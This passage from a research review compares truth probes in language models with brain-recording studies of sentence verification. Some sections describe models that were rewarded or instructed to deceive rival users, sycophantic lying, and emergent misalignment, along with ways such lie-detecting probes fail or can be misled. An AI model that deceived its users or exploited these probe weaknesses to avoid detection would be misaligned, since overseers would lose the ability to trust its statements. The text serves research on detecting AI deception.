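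The average scores are therefore the better evidence that the truth probe did not follow past belief, but they don't rule out predictability. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, and they matched the two kinds of falsehood for topic but not for log-probability. Old books assert that the aether exists, but modern texts that mention it usually say that it doesn't, so a model may not assign the old claim a high probability.

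### Statements about invented things

A model may also have no basis for calling a statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases for a statement φ, given the knowledge *K* that a model acquired in training:

- true: *P*(φ | *K*) ≥ ζ
- false: *P*(not φ | *K*) ≥ ξ
- neither: both probabilities are below their thresholds

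With both thresholds at .8, for instance, a statement with a probability of .6 would count as neither true nor false. To obtain such statements, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They combined these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, both with and without "not", and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

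An ordinary linear probe has to place the invented statements somewhere on its line from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let such probes abstain by adding conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to determine which labels are compatible with a score. They counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained. Even with this option, Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probe and the probe of Bürger and colleagues often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false.

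Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains separate classifiers for true, false and neither, and uses every token of the statement. It did better and transferred better to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they take as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood on a single axis.

But a third class could produce this result on its own. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for invented ones, with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood then lie on one axis. The mean for true statements minus the mean for all the others is (1.5, −0.5), and the same difference for false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity of these two directions is −0.8 instead of −1, and it rises further if the invented statements lie further from the other two classes.

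Invented names also make "neither" easy to detect without assessing the claim, because the words are unfamiliar and the text is improbable. Real but obscure facts would better test missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise recommend more natural examples.

They also tested whether their directions influence the model's output. They changed the activations just before the end of a statement, as in "The city of Riga is in", and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random one. Moving the activations along their "true" direction favoured the correct ending more strongly than moving them along the difference-in-means direction (standardised effects of .44 and .16). The comparison with a random ending rules out a direction that makes every word more probable, but not one that strengthens whichever ending was already probable, because "Latvia" is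 both correct and probable.

### Three ways a context can change a score

Suppose a prompt tells a model to speak as a medieval physician, and a probe then gives a higher score to the claim that bleeding strengthens a feverish patient. The score might reflect how likely such a physician would be to say this, whether the claim is true within the story, or a change in the model's own assessment of bleeding. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would favour it.

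| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Expectation | The score rises for a falsehood that the prompt asks for but does not make true in any story |
| Truth within the story | The score rises for whatever the story implies, even if another sentence is more likely to come next |
| A changed assessment | The model also relies on the claim outside the role, for instance when it answers a practical question |

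### Premises that shift a probe's verdict

Even one sentence of context can change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before statements and labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt. In one example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports "December" and contradicts "June" as the answer to when the city has its shortest period of daylight. They also used descriptions of pictures that the model could not see, where a premise about children playing in water supports the statement that they are wet.

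The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for logistic regression probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers trained these probes without premises. When also tested without premises, the probes averaged .50 on both datasets.

| Material | Label of the premises | Supported statements | Contradicted statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Correct | .78 | .24 |
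| Science questions | Incorrect | .59 | .41 |
| Pictures | Correct | .67 | .31 |
| Pictures | Incorrect | .71 | .28 |

If the scores followed truth within the context, a supporting premise labelled "incorrect" should not have raised them. If they followed the model's own estimate of whether the premise was true, the label should have made no difference. The results for science questions fall between these predictions. For pictures, the label made almost no difference, but the model had no independent information about the pictures. An association between "water" and "wet", like the one between "sparrow" and "bird" in Fischler's sentences, would explain the picture results better than the model's own estimate would.

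Irrelevant premises had large effects too. On the science questions, unrelated sentences moved this probe's score about 90 per cent as far as relevant premises did, and strings of random characters had about the same effect. Training a probe with premises present reduced these figures to between 50 and 60 per cent. A change in a probe's score when the context changes is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred something from the context.

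Schouten and colleagues found signs of inference. When they moved the activations of affirmed premises in the "false" direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scores for supported statements fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and scores for contradicted statements rose. In OLMo, instruction training made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct, which brings the scores closer to truth within the context.

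### Prompts that ask for falsehoods

A prompt that asks for lies makes false statements expected without describing a world in which they are true. Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". In this expectation-inverted dataset, they counted the true statements as lies because they violate the user's request.

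The other datasets cover definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but their AUROC was only about .55 on the expectation-inverted dataset. Because that dataset's labels are reversed, a probe that followed factual truth regardless of the prompt would score near 0, and one that followed expectation would score near 1. The prompt had largely removed the usual separation between true and false statements without fully reversing it. Truth within a story can't explain this, because the prompt describes a speaker, not a different world. The result suggests that expectation, or the instruction to be dishonest, had some influence.

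Probes trained on the expectation-inverted dataset had an AUROC of about .28 on the ordinary datasets, so they tended to score false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specialised ones, and that a probe trained on a single kind of material may miss the general ones. But their joint probe had to score true statements higher in ordinary contexts and false ones higher after a request for lies, and a direction representing what the context calls for would do both.

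This explanation accounts less well for their data on flattery. There the model either kept its original answer or abandoned it to agree with a user who claimed expertise, which counted as lying. The joint probe separated these cases too, which it could not have done by detecting agreement with the user alone. But a linear probe can combine several features, so success on every dataset does not show that it found a single property.

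Training for conversation may have widened the gap between flattery and other falsehoods. Probes trained on fictional, logical, factual and definitional statements had an AUROC of .74 on flattery in the original version of Llama 70B and .62 in the chat version.

### Personas that deny facts

Role-play is a harder case because a false statement can be both expected and true for the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer 1,486 questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a medieval physician. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character contradicted.

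In this form, a probe can tell true answers from false ones by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the false answer is the expected one. Three further tests set truth against a single other property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13 but leaves open what she will answer.
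- **Compliance:** the prompt requires square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five probes from earlier studies and, in the last row, for the researchers' new probe.

| Training material | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, with and without "not" | .63 | .61 | .98 | .62 | .07 |
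| The same statements as chat replies | .90 | .89 | 1.00 | .79 | .11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | .86 | .44 | .40 | .75 | .17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | .90 | .33 | 1.00 | .99 | .14 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | .91 | .90 | .64 | 1.00 | .03 |
| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | .98 | .98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likelihood results suggest that the probes trained on statements do not simply follow the probability of the answer. But the prompt in that test includes a "factual assessment" that gives the correct answer to each question just before the model replies. A probe could score 1.00 by detecting whether the reply matches this assessment, without drawing on the model's knowledge. The compliance results are clearer evidence of a confound, and that confound involves the required answer more than the predictable word.

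The results of the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations where the model answers that follow-up question, depended heavily on context. Its AUROC was .99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, but .33 when the same answers followed the character's prompt. A model still playing a conspiracy theorist might well treat the statement that the Moon landing was real as the lie. This is consistent with the probe tracking what is true within the role, but the same probe did not track Nora's private belief. On Gemma 4, it scored at least .99 on all three special tests and only .17 with the character's prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

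The new probe's training data also included questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. For example, after the instruction "always answer with No", the correct answer to whether oxygen has the symbol O is still "Yes", although "No" follows the instruction and is far more probable. Because this training separated truth from likelihood and compliance, high scores on those two tests were expected. The personas were a more independent test. With the character's prompt before both answers, the probe's AUROC was .98 on Llama, .90 on Gemma 3 and .99 on Gemma 4.

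Its weakest results came from fictional characters, such as .69 for the wizard on Gemma 3. Models are trained on a lot of text about these fictional worlds, which may make facts about them harder to separate from facts about the real world. Still, the generally high scores show that a model's activations can differ between ordinary truths and falsehoods even while it plays a character who denies those truths. A persona prompt therefore need not change the model's internal representation of what is true, even when it causes most probes to misclassify statements.

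### When role-play changes what a model relies on

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for changes in assessment more directly by combining probes with follow-up questions. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a historical figure lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statement, including obvious truths. The instruction did not make falsehoods the figure would have believed score as true, but at layer 30 their scores fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

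Much of this advantage did not require a matching character. When the researchers replaced the prompt with 32 biographical questions and answers about the figure, believed falsehoods had an advantage of 0.88. The advantage was 0.67 with biographies of other figures and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. As with Schouten's irrelevant premises, context can change the scores even when it gives no reason to reassess the claim. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biographies produced an advantage.

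The researchers also trained models to adopt personas. Simple persona training used 300 answers in character, while Open Character Training, a more intensive method, added the character's values and descriptions of itself. For comparison, they used models with emergent misalignment, which is broader bad behaviour caused by training on narrow harmful material, in this case bad medical advice. They then had the model assert a falsehood, objected that many experts disagree and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

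| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persona training | .05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | .12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | .28 | 56% | 82% |

After simple persona training, the model usually withdrew the character's falsehoods, although it defended 65 per cent of the true statements that the character would have accepted. It had learned to say what the character would say but relied little on those claims. Open Character Training went further and also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths. But the researchers kept the persona's prompt in place during testing, so the model may only have stayed in character more persistently.

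The models trained on bad medical advice were not playing historical characters, so it is more plausible that their assessment of the claims changed. They defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56 against 35 per cent on Llama), so a general refusal to back down can't explain the result. The comparison with the persona models is still uneven because the falsehoods were different. The rise of .28, for example, comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Retesting the intensively trained personas without their role-play prompts would show whether they still rely on the character's beliefs.

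## Reading a statement and judging it

Role-play prompts change which statements a reader or a model expects, while an instruction to judge a statement changes what they have to do with it. People asked to verify "A robin is a bird" in an experiment must work out whether it is true, settle on an answer and usually press a button, none of which silent reading requires.

A brain response that differs between true and false sentences may therefore reflect the decision or the button press. The decision depends on truth, but a signal that appears only when participants are asked for a verdict is weak evidence about ordinary reading. If participants always use the left hand for "true", preparing to move that hand coincides with judging a sentence true. The difference may also reflect surprise, since words that make a sentence false are usually less expected than words that make it true, whatever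 the task.

### Whether readers check truth unasked

Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, tested whether people evaluate sentences that they only have to read. In an earlier experiment, people had decided whether the last word of a sentence was spelled correctly. They found it easier to answer "correct" when the sentence was true ("Perfume contains scents") and "wrong" when it was false ("Soft soap is edible"), as if they had checked the facts without being asked. But repeatedly choosing between "correct" and "wrong" might itself have prompted them to evaluate the sentences. The sentences also contained no negation, so the match between their words could explain the result as well as truth could.

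Wiswede and colleagues negated half of their sentences. After each sentence, participants saw the word "true" or "false" and responded to that word, so the correct response did not depend on whether the sentence was true. Participants also did other tasks in between, which required true-or-false decisions in one condition and comparisons between sentences in the other.

Participants responded faster when the word agreed with the sentence, for instance when "false" followed a false sentence, but only in the condition that included true-or-false decisions. False sentences also produced a more negative voltage in the brain response than true ones between 500 and 1,000 ms after the last word began, again only in that condition. Mismatched words produced a larger N400 in both conditions.

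Surprise is an unlikely cause of the late negativity, because an effect of surprise should have appeared in both conditions unless the task also changed what people expected. The decision is a more likely cause. The button press is harder to rule out, because participants who knew that some trials would require a verdict may have started preparing one as soon as the sentence ended.

Wiswede and colleagues concluded that people evaluate truth automatically only when their task encourages it. Isberner and Richter (2014), in *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?*, disagree. They found signs of routine checking even when the task did not encourage it, as long as people had to process the meaning of the words.

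Experiments that require explicit judgments can't settle this dispute. *More than true or false* reports that people took longer to judge a scientific claim true when it conflicted with their beliefs, but they might have been checking the claim deliberately. In a further experiment, people therefore only had to say whether a word was blue or black. Any effect of truth on their answers would have to be involuntary. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret because, according to Isberner and Richter, someone who attends only to the colour might not check the claim at all.

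### Silent judgments of negated sentences

Researchers can ask participants to judge statements without pressing a button. In *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011), 18 German speakers listened to 32 true and 32 false negated sentences and silently judged each one. A 1.5-second pause between "cannot" and the last word gave them plenty of time to apply the negation. In a separate run, they heard word pairs that fit, such as "no summer – winter", and pairs that didn't, such as "no summer – sun".

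Between 600 and 1,000 ms after the last word began, false sentences produced a more negative voltage than true ones over the front of the head (*F* = 18.4) and a more positive voltage further back (*F* = 17.7). The word pairs produced the same pattern with smaller effects (*F* = 10.1 and 6.7, where values above about 4.5 are significant). For sentences, each effect went in the expected direction in 16 of the 18 participants, and 14 participants showed both.

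The two effects may be a single effect. Herbert and Kübler measured each voltage relative to the average of all the electrodes. Voltages measured this way add up to zero, so a positive shift at some electrodes requires a negative shift at others.

Nobody pressed a button, so hand movements can't explain the difference, but deciding whether each statement was true can. Herbert and Kübler interpreted the responses as signs of deliberate evaluation and hoped to use them to look for consciousness in patients who can't move or speak. Surprise could also explain the difference, because they reported no cloze values, and a listener who has had 1.5 seconds to think about what dogs can't do will hardly expect "bark".

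The study also cannot separate truth from match, because all the sentences were negated and the two always had opposite values. "Bark", for example, belongs with "dogs" but makes the sentence false. Herbert and Kübler argue that an effect of association would have produced a larger response to unrelated words like "speak", the opposite of what they found. That is true of the N400, but a later response might be larger for associated words. They would have needed affirmative sentences to test this.

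### Late positive responses

Many ERP researchers have looked for signs that readers are evaluating a sentence in the P600, which often follows the N400. In *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension*, Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025) separated a word's plausibility from its association with the context. In their German texts, Markus either sat down in a restaurant or left it, and then opened either the menu or his house door. Separate raters scored association and plausibility from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

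| Markus… | He opened the… | Cloze probability | Association | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat down in the restaurant | menu | .50 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| left the restaurant | menu | .04 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| left the restaurant | house door | .004 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| sat down in the restaurant | house door | 0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The 28 participants answered yes-or-no questions about the content of a third of the texts, but did not judge plausibility. The sides for "yes" and "no" changed at random. The N400 was larger for "house door" than for "menu", and the P600 was larger for implausible words than for plausible ones.

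Participants couldn't know which button they would need, or whether they would need one, so the button press can't have caused the P600 effect. They also weren't asked to judge plausibility. Surprise could explain the difference between the two "menu" texts, whose cloze values were far apart. It explains the difference between the two "house door" texts less well, because both values were close to 0, although a cloze test can miss differences between such unlikely words. The P600 in this experiment is not a response to falsehood, because a man who has left a restaurant may still open a menu, and the text gives no reason to doubt that he did.

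The task may also determine whether a late response is visible. In earlier experiments, the same group asked for plausibility judgments, and words that were both unrelated and implausible produced only an N400. Delogu and colleagues think that a P600 was present but hidden. The N400 is negative and the P600 positive, so if one contributes −3 microvolts at some moment and the other +3, the electrodes register no difference. Questions about the whole text may have led to deeper reading and a P600 large enough to detect. The researchers did not compare the two tasks within one experiment, so other differences in the materials could explain the results. Still, because the two responses might cancel, a missing late effect is poor evidence that readers failed to evaluate a sentence.

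Negation seems to delay late positive responses. In *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, spoken words that did not fit an affirmative sentence produced an N400 and then a P600. In sentences with a separate negating word, they produced no N400 effect but a larger positivity towards the front of the head in the P600 window. When a prefix carried the negation, as in "unhappy", the difference appeared even later. The delay is consistent with listeners needing time to apply a negation, but ill-fitting words are also usually unexpected, so the positivity could reflect a late form of surprise.

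### Predictable answers that are still slow

If surprise were the main reason why people are slow to accept true negated sentences, making the last word predictable should speed them up. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues tested this by measuring response times instead of EEG (*The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, 2021). Participants saw two coloured shapes and judged sentences such as "The circle is not white". People don't particularly associate circles with white, so existing associations could not favour either answer.

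When the shapes differed only in colour, people could guess that the sentence would end with the other shape's colour. When they also differed in size or pattern, the ending was harder to guess. A cloze test with 80 people confirmed this. In one of the two harder displays, people mostly mentioned the size or pattern, and in the other they divided about equally between that feature and colour.

| Sentence | Easy to predict | Other feature preferred | Both features mentioned |
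|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | .89 | .03 | .32 |
| False affirmative | .02 | .00 | .01 |
| True negated | .84 | .09 | .33 |
| False negated | .03 | .01 | .02 |

In the main experiment, participants accepted true affirmative sentences faster than they rejected false ones. With negated sentences, they were not clearly faster for true ones, even when the endings were predictable. In the picture experiments by Spychalska and colleagues, by contrast, a predictable context made the N400 smaller for true words in negated sentences too. The time taken to judge a negated sentence therefore seems to include time spent processing the negation, even when the final word is easy to predict.

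Judging whether a sentence is true may not explain all of this. Rück and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people only reported whether a sentence had mentioned the two objects in a picture. The correct answer was "yes" for every experimental sentence, so the button press did not depend on whether the sentence was true. True negated sentences still lacked the advantage that true affirmative ones had.

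Rück and colleagues also see a circularity in N400 research on negation. Some experimenters assume that readers apply "not" immediately and test whether the N400 reflects this, while others assume that the N400 would reflect immediate negation and test whether it occurs. A null result therefore counts against the N400 as a measure under the first assumption, but against immediate negation under the second.

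### Classifying patterns in the EEG

Researchers can train a classifier on the pattern of voltage across many electrodes, often separately for each moment, instead of averaging the voltage over a few. This method, called multivariate pattern analysis, is the closest EEG counterpart to a probe. *Multivariate pattern analysis of EEG reveals nuanced impact of negation* (He, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to negated sentences and found effects of negation in both the N400 window and later ones.

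A classifier can detect differences that an average over a few electrodes misses, but it doesn't identify their cause. If participants answer "true" with the left hand, a classifier trained to separate true from false sentences may learn to detect preparation of the left hand. It may also learn to detect a small N400. *Testing two step models of negative quantification* avoids part of the problem because its pattern analysis estimates the number of processing stages instead of classifying sentences as true or false. But participants were still verifying sentences against pictures, so the stages include those needed for a decision.

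Swapping the buttons between participants is a simple way to check whether a particular hand movement explains a brain response. In *Cortical oscillations and event-related brain potentials during the preparation and execution of deceptive behavior*, a colour indicated whether participants should lie. Lies produced a much larger late positivity than truthful answers (*F* = 92.4), and changing the assignment of buttons or colours did not detectably change the effect, so a particular hand movement can't explain it. But the participants were producing the lies, so the response may come from the effort of replacing a true answer and may not appear in someone who reads a false sentence.

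### Asking a model whether a statement is correct

After "The city of Paris is in France.", a language model could plausibly continue with almost any sentence. If the prompt puts that statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", the model has to produce a verdict next. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on both versions, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Adding the question changed the truth directions considerably. For simple statements about cities, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, as unrelated directions usually are. But directions from differently worded questions, including one that asked for "TRUE or FALSE", were very similar to each other. Probes trained without a question also did much worse at some layers when tested on plain and negated city statements that followed a question.

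Asking the question could help probes generalise from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of .96 on plain, negated and paired city statements without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly without the question but reached .96 with the question.

The improvement had limits. When the sums had three operations and the simple question "Is the following correct?" was used, the probe had an AUROC of only .59, even on new sums of the same kind. No instruction made probes transfer well to statements that required counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in France scored .57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored .82 on them. In the Gemma models, the questions mainly helped probes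 trained on counting to transfer to simple facts.

Poulis and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out which part of it mattered.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Similarity to the direction without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low, but higher than with a question |
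| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low, but higher than with a question |

The question barely changed the direction unless "Answer" followed the statement. The punctuation hardly mattered. "Answer:" also shifted the direction after an irrelevant opening, but in that case it did not improve transfer from arithmetic to facts. So the improvement seems to require both a question about truth and a cue to answer it.

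A probe trained at that point might detect that the statement is true or that the model is about to answer "yes". These always coincide when the model answers correctly. Similar directions for "TRUE" and "Yes" make it less likely that the probe detects one particular word, but it could still be detecting agreement, which both words express. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so the better transfer could mean that the question elicits a more general representation of truth, or only that sums and city statements now lead to the same kind of answer.

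### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how seriously this ambiguity can mislead researchers. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on cases where a model answers truthfully and tests it on cases where the model lies. In every training example, the truth is also the answer that the model should give. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". Because the probe could have learned either label, an AUROC far below 0.5 on the test cases does not establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

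Jayabahu used a game to separate the labels. A prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. In the example below, the flag is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
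|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained to predict one is therefore exactly the same probe as one trained to predict the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth is a pair that it ranks incorrectly for the prescribed answer:

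AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

On rival trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are always opposite, so a probe that scores .006 for truth must score .994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model does.

Some models learned through rewards to deceive rivals. In the original scheme, a truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2. Other models were instructed to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained probes on the activations from which the model predicts its answer, using either ally trials alone or both kinds of trial labelled with the true value. The table gives the probes' final-layer AUROCs for truth on new rival trials.

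| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | .006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with adjusted training settings | 100% | .056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | .019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | .015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 47% | .815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | .969 | 1.000 |

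The first row averages three training runs. The ally probe ranked almost every rival trial the wrong way round, but the true value could still be read perfectly from the same activations, so a low score from the ally probe is not evidence that the information is gone.

The last two models had not learned the game. They gave rivals the same value on every trial, which was false about half the time. Their ally probes still mostly followed the truth, which confirms that the training labels alone do not determine what a probe will track. In the models whose ally probes reversed, those probes ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and reversed only closer to the output.

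Including rival trials separates the true value from the prescribed answer, and changing the code on every trial separates the prescribed answer from the letter that expresses it. Delogu's random placement of "yes" and "no" similarly separated the answer from the hand used to give it. Changing the code would not be enough without rival trials, because on ally trials the prescribed answer is always the true one.

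A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial can't succeed by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because the answer means the opposite for a rival. Negation has the same algebra, with match in place of the prescribed answer and polarity in place of the role. Jayabahu draws this parallel with the work of Bürger and colleagues, who needed negated statements to isolate a general truth direction.

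The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally probes had about 350, so some of the former's advantage may come from the larger training set. Training them also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that nobody has caught lying.

A more basic limitation is that the prompt states the value of the flag, so the probe may only detect a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tested prompts from which the model had to infer the value, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that could favour either the longer or the shorter one. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later probe detects something the model has inferred. But this model deceived rivals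 in only some trials, and reward training never produced reliable deception about an inferred value.

Reading the truth from the activations also does not show that the model uses it. In the rewarded Gemma model, adding the direction from the better probe made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful. In an instructed model, the ally probe's direction changed the answers more than the better truth probe's direction did. The ally probe may have found something closer to the answer, but adding the same direction on every trial could also just favour one answer.

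Such results can also be misread if a new probe is trained for each wording of the instruction. Jayabahu found that this retraining caused much of the apparent effect of wording. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions. New ally probes for each wording had AUROCs from .080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, trained on another wording and then kept fixed, scored between .875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored .080 and the fixed one .986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

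This matters for the changes that Poulis and colleagues found, because they compared the directions of probes trained separately for each prompt. Retraining could explain some of the low similarity between those directions. But they also took a probe trained on statements without a question and applied it, without retraining, to statements that followed a question. Its performance dropped, so the question must also have changed the activations.

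## Which controls probing studies use and which they omit

A probe can pass one control and fail another. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, a probe trained on plain statements did well when the wrong answer was more likely than the right one, but failed when only the wrong answer followed the prompt's formatting rule. Passing a single control is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, and it matters which controls a study combines.

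### Eight controls in seven studies

The table covers seven studies that test probes on true and false statements. "Yes" means the control is part of the main experiments. "Partly" means it covers only some of the material or deals with the problem indirectly. "No" means the study's description of its main data and methods includes no such control, and "unclear" means the description doesn't show whether there was one.

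| Control | Marks and Tegmark | Servedio and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Ying and colleagues | Vicidomini | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing truth with polarity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching predictability | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Using each critical word equally often in true and false sentences | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
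| Rating naturalness | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Separating false from nonsensical statements | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Checking that the model knows the fact | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Varying context | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separating truth from the response | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

**Polarity.** Most of these studies now include negated statements, but a single score for the whole set can hide a failure on them. For example, if a probe gives true affirmative statements a score of 5, false affirmative ones −5, true negated ones −3 and false negated ones 3, it ranks every negated pair in the wrong order but still has an AUROC of .75 on the combined set. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the method from *Truth is Universal*, avoids this by reporting the AUROC separately for each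 polarity (1.0 in both).

**Predictability.** Only Servedio and colleagues chose falsehoods by the probability that the tested model assigned to them. Ying and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for plausible-sounding falsehoods, and Poulis and colleagues kept wrong sums within 10 of the right answer. These methods remove absurd errors, but they don't show that the tested model assigned equal probability to the true and false versions.

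**Critical words.** Marks and Tegmark chose the country in each false statement with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They did not balance their number comparisons this way. Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of the "larger than" statements, and it labelled every "smaller than" statement wrongly. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 got only 7 per cent of the "smaller than" statements right, so it may have learned little more than which numbers tend to come first. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 per cent right.

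The token at which researchers read the activations matters too. Vicidomini found an average AUROC of .534 at the critical word before the first layer had processed anything, because the words themselves differed between true and false sentences. At the full stop, which is the same in every sentence, the average was exactly .5.

None of the seven studies had people rate how natural the statements were. Marks and Tegmark chose unambiguous statements, and Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous ones, but a clear statement can still be an odd thing to say, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Nieuwland and Kuperberg compared the N400 on licensed and unlicensed negation, and nobody can make the same comparison with probes without naturalness ratings.

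The false statements in these studies mostly make sense, and the studies don't include nonsensical ones for comparison. Hagoort and colleagues did include this control, using a sentence that described trains as sour. Without it, a low probe score could mean that a statement is false or only that something is wrong with the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented cities come closest, but they test missing knowledge more than nonsense.

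Marks and Tegmark did not check whether the models knew each fact, but they used cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, which the models very probably knew. Servedio and colleagues used low perplexity as a sign that a model knew a fact, though they acknowledge that perplexity is often similar for sentences that were and weren't in the training data.

Vicidomini asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to complete 200 prompts from a large collection of facts, and it completed only 64 correctly. A linear probe had an AUROC of .854 on that collection and .989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete. The difference may reflect what the model had learned more than how well the probe worked.

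Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad state that they did not test their probes in different contexts. This could matter, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without added context. It also varies how random that context is, which helps separate the effect of relevant information from the effect of extra text.

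**Response.** Most of the studies present statements without asking for a verdict, much like silent reading in an EEG experiment. This avoids confusing truth with the response, but it doesn't test which of them a probe tracks, since the two never conflict. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a probe trained on a model's first answer stays fixed while the conversation continues. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. The facts had not changed, so the probe seems to have followed the response at least in part.

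The study by von Klinski and colleagues applies six of the eight controls at least partly, the most of any of the seven studies. The best brain experiments also omit some controls. Nieuwland and Kuperberg applied several, including naturalness ratings, but reported no cloze probabilities and included no nonsensical condition.

### Checking what a model believes

Checking what a model knows is harder in lie detection, because researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made this check and also separated truth from the response. For lies that a prompt asked for, they kept only quiz questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

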